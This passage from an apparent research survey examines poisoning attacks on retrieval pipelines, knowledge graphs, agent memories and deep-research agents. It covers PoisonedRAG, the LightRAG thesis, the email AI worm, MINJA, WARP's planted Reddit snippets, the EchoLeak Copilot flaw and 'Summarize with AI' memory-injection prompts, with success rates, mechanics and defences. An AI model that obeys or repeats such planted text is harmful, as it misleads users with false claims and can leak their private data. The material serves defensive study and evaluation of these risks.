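One of the paper's explanations, that chunking weakens PoisonedRAG's match to the question, is also hard to reconcile with how the attack works. Nie and colleagues found that the best 128-character chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept only about 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, compared with 81% for CRCP. But the standard version of PoisonedRAG includes the question word for word, and a short chunk containing the question should match it at least as well as the whole document does. Chunking could still make the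 attack fail by putting the false answer in a different chunk from the question.

The scoring may also overstate the attacks' success. In the simple pipeline, GPT-4o gave PoisonedRAG's answer to 88.2% of the Natural Questions queries and the correct answer to 32.6%. These add up to 120.8%, so at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers.

An attack's success rate against a simple pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against one that also chunks and reranks. The rate may be far too high an estimate for an attack that ignores those steps, but about right for one designed around them. Chunking and reranking don't protect against an attacker who expects them, although CRCP assumes the attacker has access either to open rerankers similar to the target's or to the target reranker's scores.

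The order of chunking and embedding can also affect how often an attack succeeds. Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing the result, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, CRCP succeeded in about 80% to 86% of cases with ordinary chunking and 70% to 77% with late chunking. With 512-character chunks, the difference almost disappeared.

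The remaining passages go into the prompt, although some research agents first narrow them down further and some pipelines have the model read each passage separately. A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, shows how the mix of passages can matter after retrieval has succeeded. It used an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations from an index of 850 chunks. Each planted passage contained the target question and a false value, such as the wrong width for a staircase.

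A single planted passage reached the model every time, but raising the number from one to five increased the attack's success rate from 16% to 22% on one half of the questions and from 11% to 27% on the other. Planted passages made up about 22% of the sources an answer cited with one planted passage and 42% with five. The genuine passages were still present, but the planted ones outweighed them more often.

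### Graphs built from documents

Some pipelines also search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales). The pipeline can answer a question by following a chain of triples, so one false triple may lead it to a wrong answer even if the rest are correct.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false triples to parts of Freebase, a large public graph. The attacker could see the graph and the question but not the correct answer, and could only combine entities and relations already in the graph. For each question, the researchers chose five wrong answers and added up to four triples supporting each, which made at most 20 false triples among about 4,200 genuine ones.

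Four question-answering systems were tested on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions, and scored with F1, which falls when a system gives wrong answers or misses correct ones.

| System | No attack | 20 random false triples | 20 targeted false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% |

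Adding more than four triples for each wrong answer made little further difference in RoG and GCR, the two systems the researchers tested this way. One reason is that RoG's share of exactly correct answers had already fallen from 45.8% to 8.9%, so it had little room to fall further.

The searches returned at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but this probably overstates exposure in a full graph. The researchers used small pieces of Freebase preselected for each question, so the false triples competed only with facts near the subject. Even when SubgraphRAG retrieved false answers, it used them only about half the time on a set of harder questions.

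Zhao and colleagues wrote directly into the graph, as an attacker could with a public one like Wikidata. A company's graph may have no public editing page, but an outsider can still write to it if the pipeline builds it automatically from documents. The assistant in He's thesis used LightRAG, which searches both text chunks and a graph built from them. One attack aimed at the text, and the other tried to create a false relation in the graph about when a rule applies. Both attacks entered as ordinary documents, with five passages for each target.

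The text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Twenty questions were vulnerable only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study, so the result doesn't show that graphs are safer. It contradicts the prediction in the thesis that the graph would be the easier target. Exposure doesn't explain the gap, because the assistant cited at least one planted passage in nearly every answer under both attacks.

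### Summaries and lost sources

A summary may leave out a planted sentence or make it more prominent, since one sentence in a 200-sentence discussion could become one of five in the summary. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with stored memories and found that attacks worked best on those that stored text in intact chunks. Summarising the planted text weakened it somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened it more. Attacks that needed the search to return several planted records together often failed because it didn't return them all.

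Losing a source label can also defeat a filter that excludes public comments. Suppose the help assistant summarises the public comments under each article and saves the summary as part of the article. A customer's false claim about 90-day refunds is now in a document labelled as a verified source, so the filter lets it through, even though the customer had no permission to edit the article.

Graph descriptions have a similar problem, because LightRAG merges what several documents say about an entity into one description that doesn't record where each part came from. In a follow-up experiment in He's thesis, a filter removed every text chunk that came from a document not on an approved list. The researcher then indexed a genuine amendment to the regulations without listing it, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment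 was listed and three when it wasn't in the index.

The filter had removed the amendment's chunks, but the amendment's content still reached the model through the graph. The amendment had distinctive wording for 16 questions, and that wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of them and in the text chunks for none. In the few attacks that succeeded despite the filter, the answers also cited no planted chunk. He's thesis examined the prompts for two of those questions and found the false claim in the graph descriptions.

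If the two routes were independent, a 24% chance through the chunks and a 10% chance through the graph would give a combined chance of 1 − (0.76 × 0.90) = 32%. Like repeated searches, the routes are unlikely to be independent, but blocking one still leaves the other open.

### Deleting a document but not its copies

Suppose somebody plants a false sentence about refunds in the middle of a 4,000-token document on the help assistant's site. With 800-token chunks starting every 400 tokens, the pipeline makes (4,000 − 800) / 400 + 1 = 9 chunks, and the sentence appears in two of them. The other figures below are invented but plausible for a system like this.

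| Derived copy | Number made | Number affected by the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed text | 1 | 1 |
| Chunks | 9 | 2 |
| Chunk vectors | 9 | 2 |
| Summary and its vector | 2 | 2 |
| Graph descriptions | 12 | 1 |
| Cached answers | 40 | 15 |
| Memory notes | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 78 | 26 |

Deleting the document from the website does not remove what the pipeline made from it. To clear that material, the operator needs a record of it. The nine chunks are simple to delete if each one stores the document's identifier. A graph description that draws on six documents has to be rewritten from the other five, and a cached answer may have no record of which passages it used.

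In the blog post *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (roughly "Data Poisoning and Knowledge-Base Contamination"), Eric (2026) tested this delay with a refund policy. The correct version allowed refunds for 30 days and an altered version for 180. When Eric withdrew the altered version without rebuilding the corpus, all five test queries still retrieved it; after a rebuild, none did. The result follows almost directly from the design, because the search read only the corpus and never checked whether the source was still valid. It illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is in commercial products. The LightRAG experiment is stronger evidence that removing one kind of copy can leave another active, though it filtered a document instead of deleting it.

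The delays can also add up. If the company rebuilds its index every night and caches answers for seven days, the assistant can cache a false answer just before the rebuild and repeat it for another week. The false sentence can affect users for up to eight days after it is deleted, and a memory note made from that cached answer could last indefinitely.

### Cached answers

A cache saves an answer so the system doesn't have to search and write again. Some caches reuse an answer only for identical questions, while others also reuse it for similar ones.

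Caching doesn't necessarily raise the average number of people who get a false answer, but it can make the number vary much more. Suppose customers ask about refunds 400 times a day, each in slightly different words, and 1% of the wordings retrieve a planted comment that always makes the model give a false answer. Without a cache, about four customers a day get the false answer. With a cache that reuses the day's first answer for everyone, the average is still four, but each day there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the false answer and a 1% chance that all 400 do.

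An attacker can change those odds by asking the first question himself. If he knows a wording that retrieves his comment, and the cache treats it as similar to other refund questions, the next 399 customers receive his answer without a search. This works only if users share a cache, so giving each user a separate one prevents it but requires more searches. A clean answer already in the cache would also block him until it expired.

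### Systems that write to their own corpus

Some systems save their own output and search it later, as many agents do with notes from past sessions. This adds ways to write to the store without adding outside contributors, because people who could previously only ask questions may now influence the saved text.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) examines assistants that search old emails when drafting replies. A planted email could make an assistant copy the attacker's text into its reply. The recipient's assistant would then store that reply, and could later retrieve it and pass the text on again.

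Whether such text spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each stored copy reaches before someone deletes it:

*r* = emails sent × P(retrieved) × P(copied | retrieved)

If an assistant sends 50 emails to people with similar assistants, retrieves the planted text while writing 10% of them and copies it into 15% of those, *r* is 0.75. Each generation is smaller than the last, and the text reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 mailboxes, including the first, before it dies out. If the retrieval rate doubles to 20%, *r* is 1.5 and the text keeps spreading until deletion, filters or a shortage of new mailboxes slows it.

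An attacker may not need to send a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which an ordinary user's questions lead an agent to save harmful records that it later retrieves when other people ask questions. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, and the paper recommends isolating memories and authenticating users.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, note that the MINJA attack got its records into memory over 95% of the time and achieved its aim about 70% of the time, but only under idealised conditions. They tested memory poisoning on agents that answer questions about patients' records, using three language models and real clinical data, and found the attacks far less effective when the memory already held legitimate records. Those records may compete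 with planted ones, much as relevant documents compete with planted text in a corpus. If so, a newly launched agent with an almost empty memory may be the easiest to attack, and an established one may still be vulnerable on subjects its users rarely raise.

Agents also save text that comes from tools and web pages. In *MemPoison*, planted text that arrived through tools or other agents corrupted the agents' behaviour more often than planted text typed by a user. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a travel page with an invisible paragraph naming a false emergency booking service and saves the claim as a fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends that service. The original page could be gone by then, and the user had not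 asked about booking services when the assistant read it.

How a system saves and retrieves notes affects how easily such attacks succeed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, that had to store the same text hundreds of times to work, so a memory that rejects duplicates would stop it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more notes, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities.

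Saved answers can also preserve a false claim after its source is gone. Suppose the help assistant adds every question and its answer to the corpus. Each saved pair includes a real customer's wording, so it is likely to match the next similar question well. If a planted comment reaches the model for 1% of 400 daily refund questions and leads to a false answer half the time, the assistant saves two false answers and 398 unaffected ones each day. The unaffected answers also match future questions, so they compete strongly with the false ones.

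The same arrangement is much more dangerous for the newly launched feature. At three questions a day, a comment that is retrieved every time and misleads the model half the time leads to about 15 false answers among the first 30 saved. If moderators delete the comment after ten days, the next customer's question can still retrieve ten saved answers, about half of them false.

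## Why content from users has no upper limit

A retrieval pipeline stores copies of what people write, and when its corpus takes in public content, the operator can't control how much they write. OpenAI called its browser agent's attack surface "effectively unbounded". This describes how the number of places where people can add text can grow, and it doesn't mean an attack is certain to reach the model.

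### A finite count with no maximum

The number of writable points is finite at any moment. Reddit holds a certain number of comments tonight, and somebody with access to its database could count them. A corpus is bounded if its operator can set a number *B* and make sure that

*W*(*t*) ≤ *B* at every future time *t*

where *W*(*t*) is the number of writable points at time *t*. The operator of a pipeline that reads public content can't set such a number. More people can join, each can open more accounts, each account can post more items, and authors can edit items they posted years ago. Edits matter even if nothing else grows, because a comment that was harmless when the operator checked it on Monday may contain a false refund policy by Tuesday. The world's population and its supply of disk space do impose limits, but they are far too high to help anyone, which is why the surface is only "effectively"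 unbounded.

| Corpus | Who can write to it | What limits the amount | Can text change after a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated store | Staff | Staff approve every document | Only with another approval |
| Company ticket system | Customers | The number of customers and any cap on tickets | Yes, if customers can edit tickets |
| Email inbox | Anyone who has the address | Spam filters and storage space | Rarely, but the sender can write again |
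| Open web | Anyone | Nothing the pipeline's operator controls | Yes, at any time |

A ticket system's maximum depends on how many customers it serves. If a software company has 10,000 customers and allows each one 20 tickets a year, it gets at most 200,000 new tickets a year. That limit will probably rise, because the company will want more customers.

Strangers can write to an inbox, and a low volume of mail gives little protection, since a single planted email was nearly always enough for the attack to succeed in Chang and colleagues' mailbox test. The inbox's owner can at least delete what strangers send. On the open web, the operator can't delete anything and can only choose which sites to read.

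### How much malicious text is live at once

Moderators remove malicious posts, so these don't necessarily pile up forever. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number present:

*L* = λ × *T*

where λ is the number of malicious posts arriving per day and *T* is the average number of days each one survives.

Suppose a forum gets one million posts a day, 1 in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious posts survive for two days on average. Then λ, the number of malicious posts arriving per day, is 100, and about 200 are live at any moment. If the forum grows to ten million posts a day and nothing else changes, about 2,000 are live. To keep the number at 200, moderators would have to cut the average survival time to just under five hours while checking ten times as many posts.

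*T* is the mean survival time, which can be much longer than the median. If 90% of malicious posts last two hours and the other 10% last 30 days, the median is two hours but the mean is about three days. The number of malicious posts live at any one time is then 37 times the number calculated from the median.

The law also assumes that every post is eventually removed. If moderators never find 1% of the forum's 100 daily malicious posts, one permanent post is added each day, and the total keeps growing even if the posting rate doesn't rise. After a year there are 365 permanent posts, compared with about 198 still online at that point that moderators will eventually remove.

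Fast removal has an extra benefit when a pipeline relies on a search index, because a post deleted before it is indexed never enters the corpus. If survival times follow an exponential distribution with mean *T*, the share of posts that last at least *d* days is e^(−*d*/*T*). With an indexing delay of six hours, 88% of posts last long enough to be indexed when the mean survival time is two days, but only 5% do when it is two hours. An agent that opens the live page can read a post immediately, so the indexing delay doesn't protect it. An index may also keep text after moderators delete it, which increases the effective *T* for the pipeline.

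### Volume and removal times on real platforms

Reddit users created 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates* by ailewu, a member of Reddit's safety policy team. Moderators and site administrators removed more than 150 million of them, or about 7%. Reddit also reported 121.4 million daily users for the last quarter of 2025, 19% more than a year earlier. Under the same assumptions as the forum example, 12 million posts and comments a day would mean 2,400 malicious ones live at any moment. Nobody knows the real share that is malicious, because the ones that escape detection don't appear in the statistics.

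When Wikipedia's editors revert an edit, they often do so quickly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated from 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia that about 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) found that when other editors reverted a newcomer's edit to an article within 48 hours, they took a median of 105 minutes. More than a fifth of the newcomers' reverted edits lasted longer than 48 hours.

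Most reverted edits are probably mistakes or ordinary vandalism, and a plausible false claim may survive longer. These measurements also leave out edits that nobody has caught. One editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. A few cases like that can greatly raise the mean without affecting the median.

*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that most comment removals on Reddit happened within three days of posting. The researchers checked 452,000 comments a week after posting and again after more than two months. About 93% of the removals they found at the second check had already happened by the first.

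Other platforms can take much longer. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used records that platforms must file under the European Union's Digital Services Act when they remove content. Fitting an exponential curve to the delays for illegal content gave a mean of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. If illegal posts arrived at the same rate on each platform, YouTube would have about 48 times as many online at once as TikTok. The real delays had longer tails than the fitted curves, so these means may be too low. False product recommendations are usually legal, and the records don't show how long those stay online.

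Reddit also says it now acts within five seconds, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Those five seconds start when the system detects a post, while *T* starts when the author publishes it. The claim appears alongside Reddit's measures against hate and violence in English text, which a false recommendation would not normally trigger. For spam, Global Dating Insights' *Reddit Reports Over 23 Million Daily Spam Views* gives Reddit's figure of about 25,000 posts and comments blocked each day, which doesn't show how many got through.

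A platform can also reduce the number of malicious posts that arrive. Many Reddit communities automatically reject posts from new accounts or from accounts with little karma, a score based on other users' votes. In the data from *Who, Why, and How* (2026), communities removed 87,123 posts for insufficient karma and 24,266 because the account was new, compared with 13,394 for spam. These rules make it harder for an attacker to use each account, but they don't limit how many the attacker can prepare in advance, and they also turn away honest newcomers.

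### How much user content agents read

Malicious posts, however many there are, can't harm a pipeline that never retrieves them. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often research agents retrieve user content, then tested an attack they call WARP. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants in Austin and how to cancel an internet contract. They chose topics where community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

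Three of the agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, are open source, so the researchers could record every page they retrieved. All three agents used the same Google search service and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. For two commercial agents, the researchers could see only the pages cited in the final report. They counted a page as user-generated content if it came from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium or Quora.

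| Agent | UGC share of retrieved pages | UGC share of cited pages | Pages cited per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 11.1 |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 28.2 |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not observable | 12.1% | 29.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not observable | 0.4% | 4.2 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the UGC pages that the open agents retrieved. The true UGC shares are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the list of eight platforms leaves out smaller forums. For example, some reports about cancelling Xfinity, an internet service, cited the provider's own customer forum, which doesn't count as UGC here.

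Gemini cited 623 pages of user-generated content (UGC) across the 176 reports, and OpenAI's agent cited three. These counts may overstate the difference in what the two agents read, because an agent can read a page without citing it. OmniThink, for example, retrieved 244 UGC pages and cited only 81. OpenAI's agent might rarely retrieve UGC, or it might retrieve it and then discard it or leave it uncited, in which case any planted text would still reach the model.

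### The content-injection barrier

Whether a site publishes user-generated content is a rough guide to how easily an attacker can write there. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) proposed a finer measure called the content-injection barrier, the practical difficulty of publishing text with a given level of publisher authority. They applied it to generative engines' answers about political parties.

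Low-barrier sources are platforms where users post freely and websites that anyone can set up. Medium-barrier sources are news organisations and companies with an editorial process, and high-barrier sources are universities and governments. Websites of the party in the question and websites of rival parties are separate categories. Two language models classified each publisher from its web address and domain registration, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed.

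In September 2025, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, 280 questions about parties in Japan and the United States, five times each. In a follow-up in May 2026, reported in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), they collected 3,861 answers using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same versions of the other two models. The figures below are the share of citations that went to low-barrier sources.

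| Model | US, 2025 | Japan, 2025 | US, 2026 | Japan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 30.9% | 19.9% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | Under 8% | 7.2% | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |

The 2025 paper's summary gives low-barrier sources as about 30% of citations, but that is true only of Gemini's answers about US parties. The falls between the two years are hard to interpret because the questions, some of the parties and the Gemini model all changed. The gap between Gemini and OpenAI's model appears in both years and matches the gap between the two companies' research agents in the WARP study. Claude cited medium-barrier sources more than the other two models did.

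The 2026 study also varied the user's stated political views and knowledge, which made almost no difference to the kinds of sources cited. Which party the question was about mattered more. In answers about the Republican Party, which was in power, 0.9% of Gemini's citations and 10.3% of GPT-5's were to the party's own sites, compared with 19.8% and 86.8% for the opposition parties. One possible reason is that other people write much more about a governing party, so its own pages compete with more sources.

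A low barrier to publishing doesn't make a page influential. In both studies, answers generally matched the wording of official sources more closely than that of low-barrier ones. In Gemini's answers about Japanese parties in 2026, low-barrier sources received 17.2% of the citations but supported only 9.8% of the text. Neither study tested planted content, so the barrier indicates where an attacker could publish most easily, but not how often an attack would work.

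### The same few pages keep coming back

An attacker who posts on a random Reddit thread will probably never reach a research agent. To find better targets, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured each page's recurrence, which is the share of questions in a topic for which the agent retrieves that page:

ρ(*u*) = (questions for which the agent retrieves page *u*) / (all questions in the topic)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in a topic. STORM retrieved 163 recurring pages of user-generated content (UGC), Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each agent retrieved at least one such page in 10 or more of the 11 topics. Gemini cited 102 UGC pages for at least two questions in the same topic. One of them, a video about cancelling Xfinity, appeared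 in 19 reports.

The set of writable points is therefore open-ended, but exposure is concentrated on a small number of pages. Agents word their searches differently from one run to the next, yet the search engine keeps returning the same popular threads. The attacker doesn't need to predict the wording of a user's question or of the agent's searches, only to find a page that many of those searches return. One page can also serve against several agents, since 37 of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages recurred in STORM as well. (The shared search service makes this overlap more likely.)

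Concentration helps defenders for the same reason. STORM's 163 recurring pages average about 15 per topic. If other topics were similar, an operator watching 200 topics would need to check about 3,000 pages regularly. That is feasible, but checking the 12 million posts and comments Reddit receives each day is not.

Watching those pages would not cap the attack surface, though. People can keep adding comments to a popular thread, so a single page can gain writable points without adding to the number of pages to watch. An attacker can also move to the next most common page.

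The list of pages will also change over time. The researchers didn't measure how quickly, but one result suggests that a page's recurrence doesn't reliably predict whether it will appear later. The vacuum-cleaner video appeared for every question in the clean runs, but the researchers later recorded no exposure for OmniThink in the one-page attack on that topic. Search results may have changed between the runs.

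The concentration varied between topics. STORM found 48 recurring UGC pages for Xfinity and one for weight-loss supplements. The Xfinity topic had 33 questions, more than any other, which gave each page more chances to appear twice. But the weight-loss and Amazon topics had 22 questions each, and STORM found 36 recurring pages for Amazon. Health websites probably dominated the results for weight loss. Topics with few recurring UGC pages generally had low exposure in the attack tests, and the two supplement topics had almost none.

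### One page, three pages or a whole community

To test the attack without posting anything online, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever a result came from a chosen page, their software added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the snippet. They targeted the most frequently retrieved user-generated page in each topic, then the top three, then every page in one community, such as a subreddit.

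For each run, they recorded exposure and whether the report cited the altered page or mentioned the promoted product. The attacker mainly wanted the report to mention the product, which never happened without exposure.

| Agent | Target | Exposure | Cited, all runs | Mentioned, all runs | Mentioned, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
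| Co-STORM | Community | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| STORM | Community | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Community | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

With one page of planted content, 38% to 51% of reports from exposed runs mentioned the product, as Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* reported. Across all runs, 22% to 37% did. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38% to 51% range as the rate at which reports cited the planted content.

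Even the overall rates may leave out some questions. STORM's one-page rates, 76% for exposure and 37% for mentions, are consistent with 109 exposures and 53 mentions in 143 runs, and 143 is the number of questions outside the two supplement topics. If the researchers did leave those topics out, counting all 176 questions would lower the rates to about 62% and 30%.

Going from one page to three raised the overall mention rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points in every agent. Altering the whole community added little more for Co-STORM. For OmniThink, it raised exposure but lowered the mention rate from 32.8% to 20.0%. OmniThink passes on only the passages that best match each part of its report, so many of the extra exposures may have come from less relevant threads.

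The results also depended on what the attacker promoted. With exposure, 67% of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's mentioned the fictional roadside-assistance company. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. The researchers suggest that the models may be more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

Exposure would probably be lower on the live web than in the study. A real attacker can add a comment to a thread, but the search engine selects which words from the page appear in the snippet. In the study, the added words always appeared. The comment would also have to get past moderation and into the search index, and the study tested neither.

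### Full threads and real questions about supplements

In another test, the researchers avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads from an archive. For each topic, they chose three threads and added about 130 words to the end of each, where the agents were least likely to read them. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved.

| Agent | Exposure | Mentioned, all runs | Mentioned, exposed runs |
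|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The paper finds that the full threads weakened the attack only modestly compared with the one-page snippet test. The three-page snippet test is a closer match, and compared with that test, the mention rate among exposed runs fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in each agent. Genuine comments in the thread seem to dilute the planted text somewhat, but they don't neutralise it. Across all runs, the mention rate fell by more than half for Co-STORM, mainly because its exposure nearly halved.

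The last attack test used 460 questions about medical supplements, many of which US regulators have not approved. The researchers added this test after moderators of supplement communities reported real attempts at manipulation. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, and planted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%).

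Among exposed runs, the mention rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in Co-STORM's one-page test, so exposure accounts for nearly all of the difference between 10% and 30.7%. These questions were more varied than the reworded ones in the main test, so no single page could cover as many of them. The 10% figure is probably a better guide to how often one page can influence answers to the questions people really ask about a subject, though it comes from one agent and holds only if the planted words appear in the snippet.

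### Blocking sources, screening text and checking reports

The most direct defence is to stop reading user content. The researchers blocked all eight UGC platforms in Co-STORM and ran the 176 questions again. The agent didn't search for replacement pages, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average grade a language model gave the reports, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The score for source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

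Those losses are small, although the paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers argue that their measures can't detect much of what is lost, such as first-hand accounts from customers, and that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The test covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink uses fewer sources, so blocking might degrade its reports more. A fixed list of blocked sites also leaves open other sites where users can post, including small forums and company message boards.

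Another defence is to screen retrieved text for manipulation. Some older attacks produced garbled text, which a filter can catch by measuring how well a language model predicts the words. The researchers tried three versions of this check on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones of the same length. The three scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The planted snippets were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would discard real comments and keep the planted ones.

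A language model could read each snippet and judge whether it looks like promotion. Checking only pages of user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The paper reports these increases but not how many planted snippets the check would catch. Honest users recommend products too, so the check would probably reject some genuine advice.

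The researchers also tested whether a finished report shows signs of tampering. They compared each successfully attacked report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers concluded that output checks of this kind don't work.

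That comparison favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, even if someone has tampered with one. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. The conclusion may still be right, since the attack changes only a sentence or two, and in normal use an operator has no known clean report for comparison.

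## Attacks seen on deployed systems

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in tests. WARP, for example, didn't run the full attack on ChatGPT or Gemini because that would have meant changing public pages, according to Help Net Security. Evidence about deployed systems is more scattered. Researchers have shown that outsiders could attack live products, moderators and security companies have reported attempts at manipulation, and several groups have counted the instructions planted on web pages. These sources document thousands of attempts but few, if any, confirmed victims.

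### Flaws in live products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's Microsoft 365 data to answer employees' questions. A stranger could have used it to steal some of that data by sending a single email. Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

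The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee didn't have to click on anything, but Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. According to the security company Checkmarx, Aim Labs described a way to make this more likely, called "RAG spraying". If Copilot then followed the instructions in the email, it could send the attacker other information it had retrieved, and the employee might see only a normal answer.

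Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Employees would have had little to notice or report, so that assurance depends mainly on what Microsoft could see in its own systems.

*Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) showed that attackers could also reach Copilot through chat messages. Copilot read Teams messages from people outside a company and didn't distinguish them from internal ones. In one example, an impostor used the same name as a real colleague. Bargury was demonstrating a weakness, not reporting an attack on a customer. Labeling external messages would help only if Copilot used the label when searching or answering.

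Both cases involve Microsoft's product, but Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen other products had already had similar flaws. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system can read private data, takes in malicious text and can send data out. Aim Labs also warns that other retrieval applications may be vulnerable. It has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against such attacks, but Willison's count supports the warning.

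### Promotion aimed at AI answers

In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026). They said companies selling these products were spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts. Users can still discuss both subjects in weekly megathreads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026).

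The moderators could see the posts, but not what AI systems did with them. Slashdot's post of the same title quotes one moderator as saying that brands have always recommended their own products in comments, so it is hard to tell how much of the promotion targets chatbots rather than the forum's readers. The simulated supplement attack suggests that real posts of this kind could work, but nobody has shown that the posts on the forum did.

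Megathreads give the moderators fewer pages to check, but companies can still write as many comments as before. If search engines rank the megathreads highly, the rule also gives those companies an obvious place to post.

The Chinese promotion network discussed earlier is better documented, because the researchers also checked which pages AI assistants cited.

Some companies bypass search. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies intended to make AI assistants remember a company or website favourably. The prompts were typically behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the company's instructions filled in. The text therefore did not need to rank in the top-*k*, and if the assistant saved it as a memory, it could affect later answers.

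All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Many of their websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

The count covers distinct prompts rather than clicks or altered memories, so the fifty prompts could have affected nobody or many thousands of people. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. His assessment is consistent with Microsoft's findings only if using the technique for marketing doesn't count as an attack.

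### Scams aimed at AI systems

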